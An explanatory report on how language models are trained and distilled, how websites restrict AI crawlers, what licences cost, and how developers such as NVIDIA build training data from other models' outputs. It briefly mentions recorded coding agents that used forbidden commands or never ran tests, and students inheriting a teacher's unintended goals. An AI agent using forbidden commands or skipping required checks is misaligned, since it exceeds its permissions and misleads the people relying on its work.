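# Restricted web access, training on other models' outputs, and inherited traits

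## How language models are trained and what it means to train on another model's outputs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, acquire their abilities by learning to predict text. Most of that text has come from the public web, where crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) collect it. Many websites now try to block these crawlers, and some charge for access. Developers also now train new models partly on text that earlier models wrote. From this text, a new model may learn not only facts and skills but also the earlier model's verbal habits, its biases or, in the worst case, a goal that nobody intended. How training works strongly affects both whether restrictions on web access drive this practice and which traits pass between models.

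### Tokens and pretraining

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A token is a short string of characters, often a whole common word or a fragment of a rarer one. Each model has a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce text, the software draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

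Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. It adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until its predictions fit a very large body of text. The textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), *Agentic Large Language Models*, writes the quantity to maximise as

$$L(\mathcal{U})=\sum_i \log P(u_i \mid u_{i-k},\dots,u_{i-1};\Theta)$$

where $u_i$ is the token at position $i$, $k$ is the number of earlier tokens the model can use, and $\Theta$ stands for the weights. This sum is the log-likelihood of the text under the model. It is never above zero, and the closer it comes to zero, the better the model predicted the text. Suppose a model gave the three tokens that actually followed probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The log-likelihood (in natural logarithms) is −0.69 − 0.22 − 2.30 = −3.22, and the one surprising token accounts for most of it. Researchers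 often report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. Here it is about 2.9, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among three equally likely tokens. A text tends to have a higher log-likelihood under a model that trained on it than under one that did not, which makes the number useful for finding out what a model was trained on.

Nobody needs to label the text for this stage because it already contains the right answers. The formula doesn't include authorship, so a sentence from a chatbot counts the same as one from a newspaper.

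Language models are trained on enormous amounts of text. SmolLM3, a small open model that van Duijn and colleagues use as an example, was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens of web text, mathematics and code. Developers often start with Common Crawl, a non-profit's snapshot of billions of web pages, and derive cleaner sets from it, such as C4, a filtered selection of English text. They strip out menus and boilerplate, remove duplicates, filter out toxic language and give extra weight to sources such as Wikipedia and books. Some also buy licences to archives that a crawler cannot reach or is not allowed to copy. Some of the text comes from other models, either because the developer had them write it or because people had posted it on pages that the crawler collected.

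### Fine-tuning

A pretrained model continues text, so it is not yet a good assistant and may respond to a question with more questions. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as prompts paired with good answers. The usual objective is still log-likelihood, but computed only on the answers. The base model is the model, with its particular weights, that fine-tuning starts from. Two assistants built from the same base model therefore start with identical weights, even if their developers fine-tune them on very different data.

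People wrote the early fine-tuning sets. Natural Instructions, for example, contains 61 tasks with human-written instructions and 193,000 worked examples. Extending such sets by hand is slow and expensive. The later Self-Instruct method starts from a small set of human-written instructions and has a model produce new tasks, inputs and answers in bulk. Van Duijn and colleagues report that a similar collection, Unnatural Instructions, gave results comparable to those from human-curated data, even though the model-written examples were somewhat noisy. A further step, preference tuning, needs judgements of which answer is better. Human raters supplied these at first, but now a stronger model often does. Another model can therefore take part in training as a judge even if it wrote none of the training text.

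Companies publish little about their data, so it is harder to establish how routine this has become. In *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 practitioners and 10 experts in responsible AI at 14 organisations in the United States. The practitioners used one model to produce data or scores for another at nearly every stage, including pretraining. For example, they generated synthetic legal documents or medical records when privacy rules prevented them from using real ones. They did most of their checking by looking over samples by hand. The interviews date from the summer of 2024 and the sample is small, so they show that the practice was established by then but not what share of training data it supplied.

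### Two forms of distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. *KDFP* (2026), a paper on distillation methods, traces the idea to Bucilua and colleagues, who in 2006 used large models to generate training data for smaller classifiers. In 2015 Hinton and colleagues reframed distillation as training the student to match the teacher's probabilities. Both approaches are still used for language models, where training on generated data is called "black-box" distillation and matching probabilities is called "white-box" distillation.

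In the white-box form the student learns from the teacher's full probability distribution at each position. Write $q$ for the teacher's distribution and $p_\theta$ for the student's. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is typically

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_t \sum_v q(v\mid x_{<t})\,\log\frac{q(v\mid x_{<t})}{p_\theta(v\mid x_{<t})}\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a text, $x_{<t}$ is the part of $x$ before position $t$, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

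In the black-box form the student sees only text that the teacher wrote. *SODA* (2026), a paper on this setting, gives the standard loss, which goes back to Kim and Rush in 2016:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Now $x$ is a prompt and $y$ is the teacher's answer to it. This is ordinary fine-tuning, except that the answers come from the teacher instead of a human annotator.

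A toy case with a three-token vocabulary and the opening "She asked for a cup of" shows the difference. With either loss, a training step changes the student's raw score for each token in proportion to the target probability minus the student's probability for that token.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push, full distribution | Push, after the teacher writes "tea" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.70 | 0.50 | +0.20 | +0.50 |
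| coffee | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| water | 0.05 | 0.25 | −0.20 | −0.25 |

With the full distribution, the loss is 0.70 ln(0.70/0.50) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.25) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.25), or about 0.155. The student's score for "coffee" already matches the teacher's, so it doesn't change. If the student sees only text and the teacher's sampled word is "tea", the loss is −ln 0.50, or 0.693, and the training step lowers the scores for "coffee" and "water" equally. The student doesn't learn from this step that the teacher gives coffee five times the probability of water. Engineers call this extra information "dark knowledge", and they often make it more prominent by flattening the teacher's and student's distributions with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 become 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14.

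But the information is lost only from that one draw. If the teacher answers the same prompt many times, it writes "coffee" a quarter of the time and "water" one time in twenty. The average text-only loss is then 0.70 × 0.693 + 0.30 × 1.386 = 0.901. Subtracting 0.746, a constant that measures the randomness of the teacher's own choices, leaves 0.155, the same as before. The average pushes are also the same, so training on text is a noisy version of training on probabilities. In real data a long context hardly ever recurs, so the student gets only one draw for each, and the averaging has to happen across many similar contexts. Still, if the teacher gives a word a slightly higher probability, it will write that word slightly more often, and a student trained on enough of the text can acquire the same tendency without being given the probabilities. The averages match for unfiltered samples at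 the teacher's normal temperature. If a developer discards some of the answers, the student trains on the distribution of those that remain.

Most examples of either form of distillation involve fine-tuning, but developers can also distil during pretraining. *ALRA* (2026) proposes a way to match distributions at that stage.

### Why outsiders usually get only text

Matching distributions requires the teacher's probabilities at every position, normally over a shared vocabulary. Closed models do not expose these probabilities, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out, so the student can learn only from the teacher's text. Methods for bridging different vocabularies are of little use here because they still need the teacher's internal values, which are typically unavailable for leading models such as GPT-5, according to *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*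 (2026).

Outsiders reach these models through an API, a paid interface that takes in a prompt and returns an answer. Some APIs also return a few probabilities. OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* describes an interface that returns log-probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, out of a vocabulary of many thousands. That might well be enough, since *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that even developers with full access sometimes store only the top few values to save space. The greater obstacle is that support varies by model and is patchy for the newer ones. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" but reports getting some values from GPT-5.1.

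A customer could estimate the probabilities by requesting many answers to the same prompt. The same OpenAI interface allows up to 128 answers per prompt and charges for all of them. With 128 answers, the estimate for "coffee" in the example above would have a standard error of about four percentage points. That estimate covers only one position, and a 500-token answer has 500 positions, each needing its own set of samples. Nearly all customers would do better to spend the money on answers to new prompts.

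### Whose model is the teacher

A company faces the fewest legal obstacles and has the most technical access when it distils its own larger model. It needs nobody's permission, it can use all of the teacher's internal values, and its main cost is the computing time for running the teacher. Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service* sells a version of this to selected customers. The customer supplies up to 50,000 prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro answers them, and Gemini 2.5 Flash trains on the answers, the teacher's raw reasoning and its probability distributions. The finished student runs on Google's platform. The student is likely to inherit traits from its teacher, but inheritance is hard to isolate because two models from one company may also resemble each other through shared pretraining data or methods.

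An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, gives an outsider nearly the same technical access as its own developer has. The outsider pays for hardware instead of paying per answer, and the licence determines what use is allowed. Besides training a new model on the open model's outputs, the outsider can fine-tune its weights directly. The fine-tuned model starts with the original's traits, and any that remain were copied with the weights rather than learned from outputs. From outside, though, it may look much the same as a model trained on outputs.

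A developer who trains on a competitor's closed model pays by the token, gets text and usually lacks permission. Futurism's *Stealing from Thieves* reported in February 2026 that Google had complained of "distillation attacks", in which agents queried Gemini up to 100,000 times, and called them a breach of its terms of service. The article was unsympathetic because Google had itself freely collected other people's work. It is legally unclear whether this kind of copying is theft. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, asks what has been stolen if copyright does not cover a model's outputs. A breach of contract may be easier to argue. In September, Kobie (2026), in *What is AI distillation?*, described US officials' accusations that Chinese firms had copied frontier models in this way. By December, according to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target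 in China After Rivals Crack Down*, Chinese developers were rushing to Gemini because Anthropic and OpenAI had made their models harder to distil.

A model trained on a closed model's outputs can learn only from the text of those outputs, and it normally starts from an unrelated base model. Both limits should narrow what it can inherit. But its developer has strong reasons not to disclose which model produced the training text, so outsiders may have to infer the connection from the finished model.

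### Four links in the claim

The worry that restricted web access leads to inherited flaws combines four claims: websites are restricting access for AI training, developers are turning to model outputs as a result, traits pass from teacher to student through those outputs, and someone who examines the student afterwards can detect that this happened.

Each of these claims could be true even if the others were false. Sites may announce restrictions that crawlers ignore. Even where restrictions work, developers may have other reasons for using model-written text. It is cheap, and they can specify its style and difficulty. Van Duijn and colleagues also cite a projection that developers will have used the whole stock of public human-written text by about 2028, a shortage that website restrictions would not have caused. Traits could pass from teacher to student even if restrictions had no influence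 on the choice of training data, since the student's weights depend on the data, whatever the reason for choosing it. A test may establish that a student trained on a certain teacher's outputs without showing that a particular bias came from that teacher, because the student could have picked up the same bias from the web. A trait may also pass to the student without any available test detecting it.

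## How sites restrict AI training and what permission costs

Website owners who don't want AI developers to train on their text can object in their terms of service, ask crawlers to stay away, block them, or charge for access. Objections and requests work only if the crawler's operator complies, but blocking works against any crawler the server recognises.

### Terms of service and robots.txt

Terms of service are the weakest barrier. Site owners write them in ordinary language on a separate page, which a crawler can skip while downloading the rest of the site. Owners can enforce them only afterward, in court, if at all. Clauses about AI are also rare. In *Who sets the consent signal?*, Lawenda (2026) sampled 8,000 sites with terms pages in each of five European countries and estimated that between 0.005% and 0.092% of all reachable sites refuse text mining or AI training in their terms.

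Nearly all refusals appear in robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on the site. The convention dates from 1994. The file names crawlers and lists the paths that each may not fetch. A site can ask OpenAI's training crawler to stay away entirely with two lines, "User-agent: GPTBot" and "Disallow: /". The large developers use different names for different jobs, so a site can refuse GPTBot and still admit OAI-SearchBot, which builds a search index, and ChatGPT-User, which fetches a page when somebody asks the chatbot about it. Google-Extended, by contrast, is only a name that a site can put in robots.txt to limit some AI uses of its pages. Googlebot, the search crawler, fetches those pages either way.

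A crawler that ignores robots.txt receives the page like any other visitor. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) quotes the technical standard, which says that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". The rules may still have legal weight. Lawenda explains that EU copyright law allows anyone to mine text they can lawfully access unless the rightholder has reserved that use "by machine-readable means", and that the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to identify and respect such reservations. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025), a study of news sites by Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, cites legal scholarship arguing that operators whose crawlers violate robots.txt may face legal consequences.

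### Whether crawlers obey

Most well-known training crawlers seem to obey robots.txt. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) monitored crawlers on the researchers' own servers and found that most AI companies respected the file, with exceptions that included Meta's crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, read the research up to 2025 as showing that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl all complied, so Meta's record is in dispute.

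*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) reports a controlled experiment with three versions of robots.txt, each stricter than the last. Bots complied less as the rules tightened. Search-engine optimisation bots complied most, search engines' own crawlers were among the least compliant, and AI crawlers fell in between. Sites that object to training nearly always use the strictest rule, a ban on the entire site. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that when reputable news sites name an AI crawler, they impose this ban 98.4% of the time.

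The highest figures for bots ignoring robots.txt come from TollBit, which sells content licensing and bot monitoring and so has an interest in the problem. Digiday reported TollBit's finding that 30% of AI bot scrapes in the last quarter of 2025 bypassed explicit robots.txt rules, with a rate of 42% for ChatGPT-User. PPC Land's *15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed URLs, TollBit finds* (2026) reports that about 15% of the page-fetching agents TollBit identified in Europe in the first half of 2026 reached pages that sites had put off limits. The two figures don't show a decline, because the first is a share of scrapes and the second a share of agents. The European figure also covers bots that fetch single pages on request, not training crawlers. In December 2025 OpenAI dropped its promise that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt, reasoning that a fetch requested by a user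 isn't automated crawling.

This distinction is not fully reliable, though. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a company trains on its users' conversations, a page that disallows GPTBot but not ChatGPT-User can still enter the training data through a user's chat. At least one training crawler also appears to violate sites' restrictions. ByteDance's Bytespider, which Mehri and colleagues class as a training crawler, reached forbidden pages on roughly half of the European sites that named it, according to Relevant Audience's *TollBit finds 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached URLs*.

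### Content Signals and other opt-outs

A robots.txt ban has to name each crawler, so it doesn't exclude new ones the site owner hasn't heard of. Content Signals let owners specify which uses they allow instead. Cloudflare, whose network carries the traffic of more than 20% of the web, introduced them in September 2025. A line such as "Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no" means that any crawler may index the page but its operator may not train on it. Cloudflare (2025) counted 3.8 million domains already using its ready-made robots.txt to refuse training. The signal is only a request, so an operator that ignores it can still crawl the page.

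Few sites use rival formats. The TDM Reservation Protocol, which lets a site reserve its text-mining rights in a dedicated file, header or tag, is legally the most explicit of these. Lawenda found files that used it to opt out on at most 173 domains in any of the five countries. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the "noai" page tag on under 0.2% of popular sites.

### Blocking at the network

A site's own server, or a company such as Cloudflare that handles its traffic, can inspect each request and refuse those from AI crawlers. The crawler then gets an error instead of the text, which it can't ignore, though its operator can try to get around the block. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested pages under the names of AI crawlers and found that 16.9% of reputable news sites refused requests under both of the Anthropic names they tried. The refusals depended entirely on the name in the request,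 so a crawler that gave a different name would have got in. In 2025, Cloudflare removed the search company Perplexity from its list of verified bots after documenting undeclared crawlers that posed as an ordinary browser, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* (2026).

Googlebot, Apple's Applebot and Microsoft's Bingbot are mixed-use crawlers, which gather pages for both search and training, so a site that blocks them disappears from search results. Cloudflare changed its approach to these crawlers twice in the summer of 2026. In July, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that from 15 September, domains new to Cloudflare would block training crawlers by default on pages with ads. Mixed-use crawlers would count as training crawlers, so any customer who blocked training would also block Googlebot.

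Cloudflare dropped this plan. Under the milder default set out in Lee's August post, *Say it once*, new customers who tick a box saying that their domain earns money from ads start with training disallowed, and other new customers start with no restrictions. On 15 September, Cloudflare settled what "disallowed" means, in what *Have it both ways* (Cloudflare, 2026) calls a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. According to Rijo's *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (2026), Cloudflare refuses the training-only crawlers of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, but lets the three mixed-use crawlers through and puts a no-training request for them in robots.txt. A stricter setting, "Block", still exists, but it now also removes the site from search.

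Google, Apple and Microsoft therefore receive the page with a request not to train on it, while their competitors don't receive the page at all. Southern (2026) reports in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot* that Google and Apple honour training opt-outs. Microsoft plans to support the new rule in early 2027. To keep their access, operators of mixed-use crawlers must also show site owners which pages they made available for training. In August, PPC Land noted that no major operator offered such a record, which site owners need to check whether their request had any effect.

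News publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to research from Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School cited by PPC Land.

### Paywalls and pay-per-crawl

A paywall protects text more firmly if the server withholds the article, so that a crawler without a subscriber's login gets only a summary or the opening paragraphs. Some paywalls send the whole article and hide it in the browser, which stops readers more effectively than it stops crawlers. Crawlers can also get copies posted on other sites.

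Pay-per-crawl charges crawlers for each request. Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025) describes a system in which the site owner sets the price and chooses which crawlers must pay it. The server answers an unpaid request with code 402, "Payment Required", and the crawler can accept the price in a header, a line of machine-readable information sent with its request. By December 2025, according to Cloudflare's *Pay Per Crawl (Private beta)* (2025), verified crawlers could look up which domains were charging, but the service was still in private testing.

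Cloudflare is now turning the scheme into "Pay Per Use". In *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy wrote in July 2026 that crawling was "a crude measure of value", since an AI service might fetch a page once and cite it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. One partner, Ceramic.ai, pays publishers when their content appears in its search results. These payments are for search, and developers who want permission to train still mostly have to negotiate a licence.

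### How many sites restrict training

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues published an audit of 14,000 domains that supplied major training sets. They found that, within a year, new restrictions had closed off more than 5% of the tokens in C4 and more than 28% of its most critical sources. Restriction rates in later surveys range from under 1% to 60%.

| Study | Sites | What counts as a restriction | Share |
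|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Top million sites by Chrome visits, 2025 | Full ban on GPTBot | 10.6% |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Top thousand of these | Full ban on GPTBot | 25.2% |
| Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues | 3,179 reputable news sites with a robots.txt file, 2025 | Full ban on any of 63 AI crawlers | 60.0% |
| Lawenda | 3.4 million sites in five countries, October 2026 | Full ban on an AI crawler, or another AI opt-out | 0.70% to 3.82% |
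| Mehri and colleagues | 569 startup sites, October 2026 | Ban on a training crawler from at least one of six common paths | 3.2% |

Differences in definition explain a little of this spread. A survey that counts bans on any of 63 crawlers will find more restricted sites than a survey that counts only bans on GPTBot. Lawenda left out sites that ban all crawlers without naming AI, but including them raises the range only to 1.19% to 4.03%.

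The choice of sites matters far more. Popular sites restrict training much more often than obscure ones. In Germany, 0.70% of all listed sites opt out, but Lawenda found a rate of 31.3% among the 131 that rank in the world's top 10,000. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found differences by type of business, with GPTBot banned on over 14% of news and politics sites but only 4% of shopping sites. Online shops want chatbots to recommend their products. Software startups also want to be found, which probably explains the low rate reported by Mehri and colleagues, who run a company that measures visibility in AI answers.

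Many sites opt out of AI training without their owners having decided to. Lawenda compared robots.txt files with the templates that web platforms supply and found that vendor defaults, which apply unless the owner changes them, produced between 15% and 78% of the opt-outs, depending on the country. The share was highest in the Czech Republic, where Shoptet, a platform for online shops, appears to have added a no-training signal to its customers' files in August or September 2026. Without that template, the Czech opt-out rate would drop from 3.82% to 0.84%. Defaults like this reach 60% to 95% of a platform's sites, while settings that owners must switch on themselves reach at most 2.1%. One company's decision can therefore multiply a national rate within weeks, and much of the content then opted out is product listings.

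Many surveys also undercount opt-outs because they take their lists of sites from Common Crawl. Its crawler, CCBot, obeys robots.txt, so a site that bans it rarely enters the archive, and a list drawn from the archive omits many of the sites that refuse crawling. Lawenda measured the effect in Slovakia, the only one of the five countries whose registry publishes every domain name. In a random sample of 10,000 registered domains, 4.78% of the reachable sites missing from the Common Crawl list opted out, compared with 2.94% of those on it. Without the opt-outs that name CCBot, the rates were 2.59% and 2.03%, a gap small enough to be chance. Overall, 4.30% of the reachable sites in the sample opted out, so the list had missed about a third of the opt-outs.

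Surveys of robots.txt also miss network blocks. Rijo reports that 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, while Lawenda found the company's ready-made robots.txt on at most about 2% of the sites Cloudflare serves in any of the five countries. The two figures cover different sets of sites, but network blocks probably explain part of the gap.

For a developer, the share of usable text matters more than the share of usable sites. Lawenda reports that Longpre and colleagues found restrictive rules on 26.5% of the 2,000 domains that supplied the most tokens, compared with 3.4% of a random sample of domains from the same training sets. The low rates for whole countries probably understate the share of websites with restrictions, and the restricted share of the text developers most want is probably much higher.

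### Which text goes missing

Bans on AI crawlers restrict access to reliable news far more than to misinformation. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues compared 3,369 news sites that the rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check considers reputable with 710 that it associates with misinformation. Among those with a working robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable sites banned at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share of reputable sites with a ban had risen from 23% in September 2023, while the share of misinformation sites stayed below 10% throughout.

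Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the same pattern for GPTBot alone. Among outlets rated high for factual reporting, 55.4% banned it, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. By political leaning, the figures were 58.0% for neutral outlets, 19.6% for left-leaning ones and 4.1% for right-leaning ones. Both studies use ratings from the same organisation, so any errors in those ratings would affect both, but the gap is too wide for a few doubtful ratings to explain.

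It is harder to show that training data has got worse as a result. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a cleaned English selection from Common Crawl. The share of tokens from highly factual news sources fell from 0.46% to 0.26%, while the shares of hyperpartisan material on both the left and the right rose. These changes fit the pattern of blocking, but Common Crawl's coverage also changes for other reasons, and the comparison can't separate the causes. General quality held up, and the share of FineWeb that a model scored as educational enough for FineWeb-Edu, a stricter selection, rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards.

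Developers lose less from a crawling ban if they already have copies of the site's pages. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from domains that by August 2025 refused Common Crawl access to those same pages, and the earlier copies are still in the dataset. A ban therefore mainly deprives a developer of what the site publishes afterward, which matters a great deal for news and much less for a chemistry tutorial.

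### What permission costs

Publishers that ban crawlers are often willing to license their content. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, *Bild*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde* allowed OpenAI's crawlers while banning others, and traced such exceptions to licensing agreements. Publishers and AI platforms signed more than 50 major agreements in the year to mid-2026, according to a Cloudflare count reported by IT Brief New Zealand.

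The parties to licensing deals rarely publish the sums, but Reddit's February 2024 filing for a stock market listing disclosed data licences worth $203 million over two to three years. That May, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that its parent company News Corp's deal with OpenAI was worth more than $250 million over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's services. In 2025 the *Journal* reported that Amazon would pay the *New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year. Book licences have been priced per title. In late 2024 HarperCollins offered some of its authors a three-year licence at $5,000 per book, with half going to the author.

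Each site sets its own pay-per-crawl rate, so there is no standard price. If every page cost one cent and held 1,000 tokens, the 11.2 trillion tokens used to train SmolLM3, a small model, would require 11.2 billion pages and cost $112 million.

In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay about $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 per work, to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors. This is the largest known payment over training data. The settlement concerned copies the company had downloaded from pirate libraries and did not license future training. The judge had earlier ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. Under that ruling, a developer could legally obtain a book for training for the cost of buying and scanning a copy.

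Developers now pay tens of millions of dollars a year for some archives whose public pages they used to crawl for free, though most of the web is still free to crawl. But the disclosed sums don't show that licences have become more expensive since 2024. The News Corp deal works out at about $50 million a year, and the later *New York Times* deal at half that or less. The two deals also cover different archives and different uses, such as showing excerpts in a chatbot's answers.

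Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Amazon can afford these licences, and some publishers sell to several of them. A university group or a small startup can't pay $20 million a year for one newspaper. Such groups can use sites that remain open, old copies of restricted sites in public datasets, or text bought by the token from another model.

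## How developers train on other models' outputs, and how much

Outsiders can tell how much model-written text a model was trained on only if its developer publishes the makeup of the training data. NVIDIA gives some of the fullest accounts. It releases the weights of its Nemotron models and most of their training data, and its technical reports often name the model that wrote a dataset. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no comparable breakdown. For example, Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (2025) lists internally generated synthetic data as part of the training data but doesn't give an amount.

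### Rewriting web pages

By volume, developers use other models' outputs most when they have a model rewrite web pages that a crawler has already collected. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes how NVIDIA did this for a model pretrained on 25 trillion tokens. NVIDIA used classifiers to sort Common Crawl pages by quality and discarded the lowest tiers. It then used fixed prompts to have Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rephrase higher-quality pages or write questions and answers about them. NVIDIA had previously rewritten only its top tier. This time it also applied five prompts to the next tier down, in 110 web snapshots from 2013 to 2025, and got 2.1 trillion new tokens.

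The same Qwen model translated pages from nine languages into English, and the classifiers chose which translations to keep. After NVIDIA had started training its own model, it noticed that the classifiers had wrongly given high scores to translated advertisements and everyday conversations. A further filter removed 10.6% of the tokens from the version NVIDIA released to the public.

A student model trained on rewritten pages gets most of its facts from the original pages and its phrasing from the rewriter. If the rewriter introduces an error, the student may learn it. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, therefore compared each rewrite with its original when it prepared data for Kimi K2 in 2025. It also tested whether rewriting works better than repetition. A model trained once on each of ten different rewrites per text scored 28.9% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions,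 compared with 23.8% for a model trained ten times on the original texts.

Translation can also supply training text in languages that have little of it online. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA had a model translate English documents into twelve Indian languages and kept the translations that passed a quality check. People reviewed only a sample, to improve the prompts and checks.

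### Generating textbook-like text

Here the teacher uses a web page only as a starting point for new text. To make mathematics textbooks for Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA classified mathematical web pages by educational level and kept those at undergraduate level or above. A model then developed each page into a textbook section with definitions and worked examples. For a related dataset, the model used a scientific document to write an article that implements an advanced algorithm in Python. The student gets explanations in a regular, complete form that is rare on the web, but the choice of topics and examples comes from the teacher.

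Microsoft's Phi-4 (December 2024) relied on such text more heavily than most well-known models. According to its technical report, its roughly 10 trillion training tokens were 40% synthetic text, 15% rewritten web pages, 15% ordinary web pages, 20% code and 10% text from sources such as books and academic papers. Microsoft had generated only about 400 billion synthetic tokens, so it trained Phi-4 on them many times. The report names GPT-4, a closed model from Microsoft's partner OpenAI, as the teacher.

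SYNTH, an open dataset for small models, contains no ordinary web text. According to the reference list of *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026), its 2025 release had almost 80 million texts that models generated from 58,698 Wikipedia and Wikibooks articles, or about 1,360 per article. *It's All Training* (2026) reports that models trained on SYNTH were the most factually accurate of their size, despite using 10 to 140 times fewer training tokens. When asked about people and things outside the source articles, one of these models declined to answer 67% of the time, compared with 7% for a similar model trained on web text. Training data can therefore affect whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know.

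### Producing worked solutions and reasoning traces

Reasoning traces, the intermediate steps a model writes before its answer, are now a standard kind of training text. NVIDIA made one set for the pretraining of Nemotron 3 Nano as follows:

1. Filters reduced a large web collection to about 14 million advanced scientific documents, and NVIDIA sampled these to cover as many subjects as possible.
2. Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, a larger Qwen model, read a passage of up to 4,096 characters and wrote a difficult question inspired by it.
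3. The same model answered the question without seeing the passage, so it had to reason instead of looking the answer up.
4. NVIDIA filtered the traces to remove what it calls "model-specific idiosyncrasies" and limited their length.

This produced 4.3 million examples and 31.7 billion tokens. Fine-tuning uses far more traces relative to its size. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), two versions of DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model, supplied 3.7 million mathematics solutions, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B supplied 3.5 million programming traces. NVIDIA says it chose GPT-OSS for its reasoning ability and "good verbosity", so it wanted the student model to learn the teacher's style as well as its reasoning.

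When a program can check the answer, developers have the teacher model try several times and keep only the answers that pass. NVIDIA compiled and ran candidate programs for graphics chips, compared their results with a reference, and kept the fastest correct one. For formal proofs, a proof checker confirmed 920,000 attempts, and further filtering left 300,000 examples. These checks catch wrong results, but they don't assess whether the reasoning behind a correct result was sound or what tone it had.

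Some unwanted content therefore needs its own filter. In an internal audit of the data for Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA found that some teacher models occasionally produced traces and answers that sided with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. It searched for phrases such as "our values" and deleted every matching example. Such a filter catches only the phrases its developers thought to include.

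A developer can also use its own model as the teacher. In January 2025, DeepSeek collected about 800,000 samples with the help of its R1 model, roughly 600,000 of them reasoning traces. It then used the samples to fine-tune smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, which learned to reason from them.

### Recording agents that use tools

An agent is a model that acts through tools, such as a search engine or a computer's command line. Developers give a capable model a task, record every action and result, and fine-tune the student on the recording. The student learns what to do next in a given situation, including how to recover after a mistake.

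NVIDIA built search tasks for Nemotron 3 Ultra by following chains of four to eight facts through Wikidata, a public database, and writing questions that could be answered only by retracing the chain. MiniMax 2.1, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, then solved them using a search engine. For command-line work, DeepSeek-V3.2 generated some of the tasks and carried them out, contributing to a set of about 370,000 conversations.

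Recordings of agents need to be filtered for more than success at the task. NVIDIA notes that many recordings of agents fixing real software bugs would teach bad habits even though the agent finished the job. It rejected recordings in which the agent used forbidden commands, got stuck in a loop of editing and testing, left debugging code in the final version or never ran the tests.

Sometimes language models generate every part of a training conversation. In one Nemotron 3 Nano dataset, they simulated the user, the agent and the tools, and another model discarded conversations in which any of them acted against its assigned goal. Moonshot used a similar method for Kimi K2, with more than 3,000 real tools and about 20,000 invented ones.

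### Using models as graders

A grading model receives a prompt and one or more answers, and scores the answers or chooses among them. GLM-5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, wrote several answers to each prompt in Nemotron 3 Ultra's chat data. A grader that NVIDIA had trained then picked the best one for the student to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the student writes the answers itself, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. Either way, the student can pick up the grader's preferences.

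A developer can also create preference labels without a grader. For its Olmo 3 reasoning models (2025), the non-profit Ai2 paired an answer from Qwen3-32B with one from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B and labelled the larger model's answer as preferred. The Olmo models learned from the difference between the two answers.

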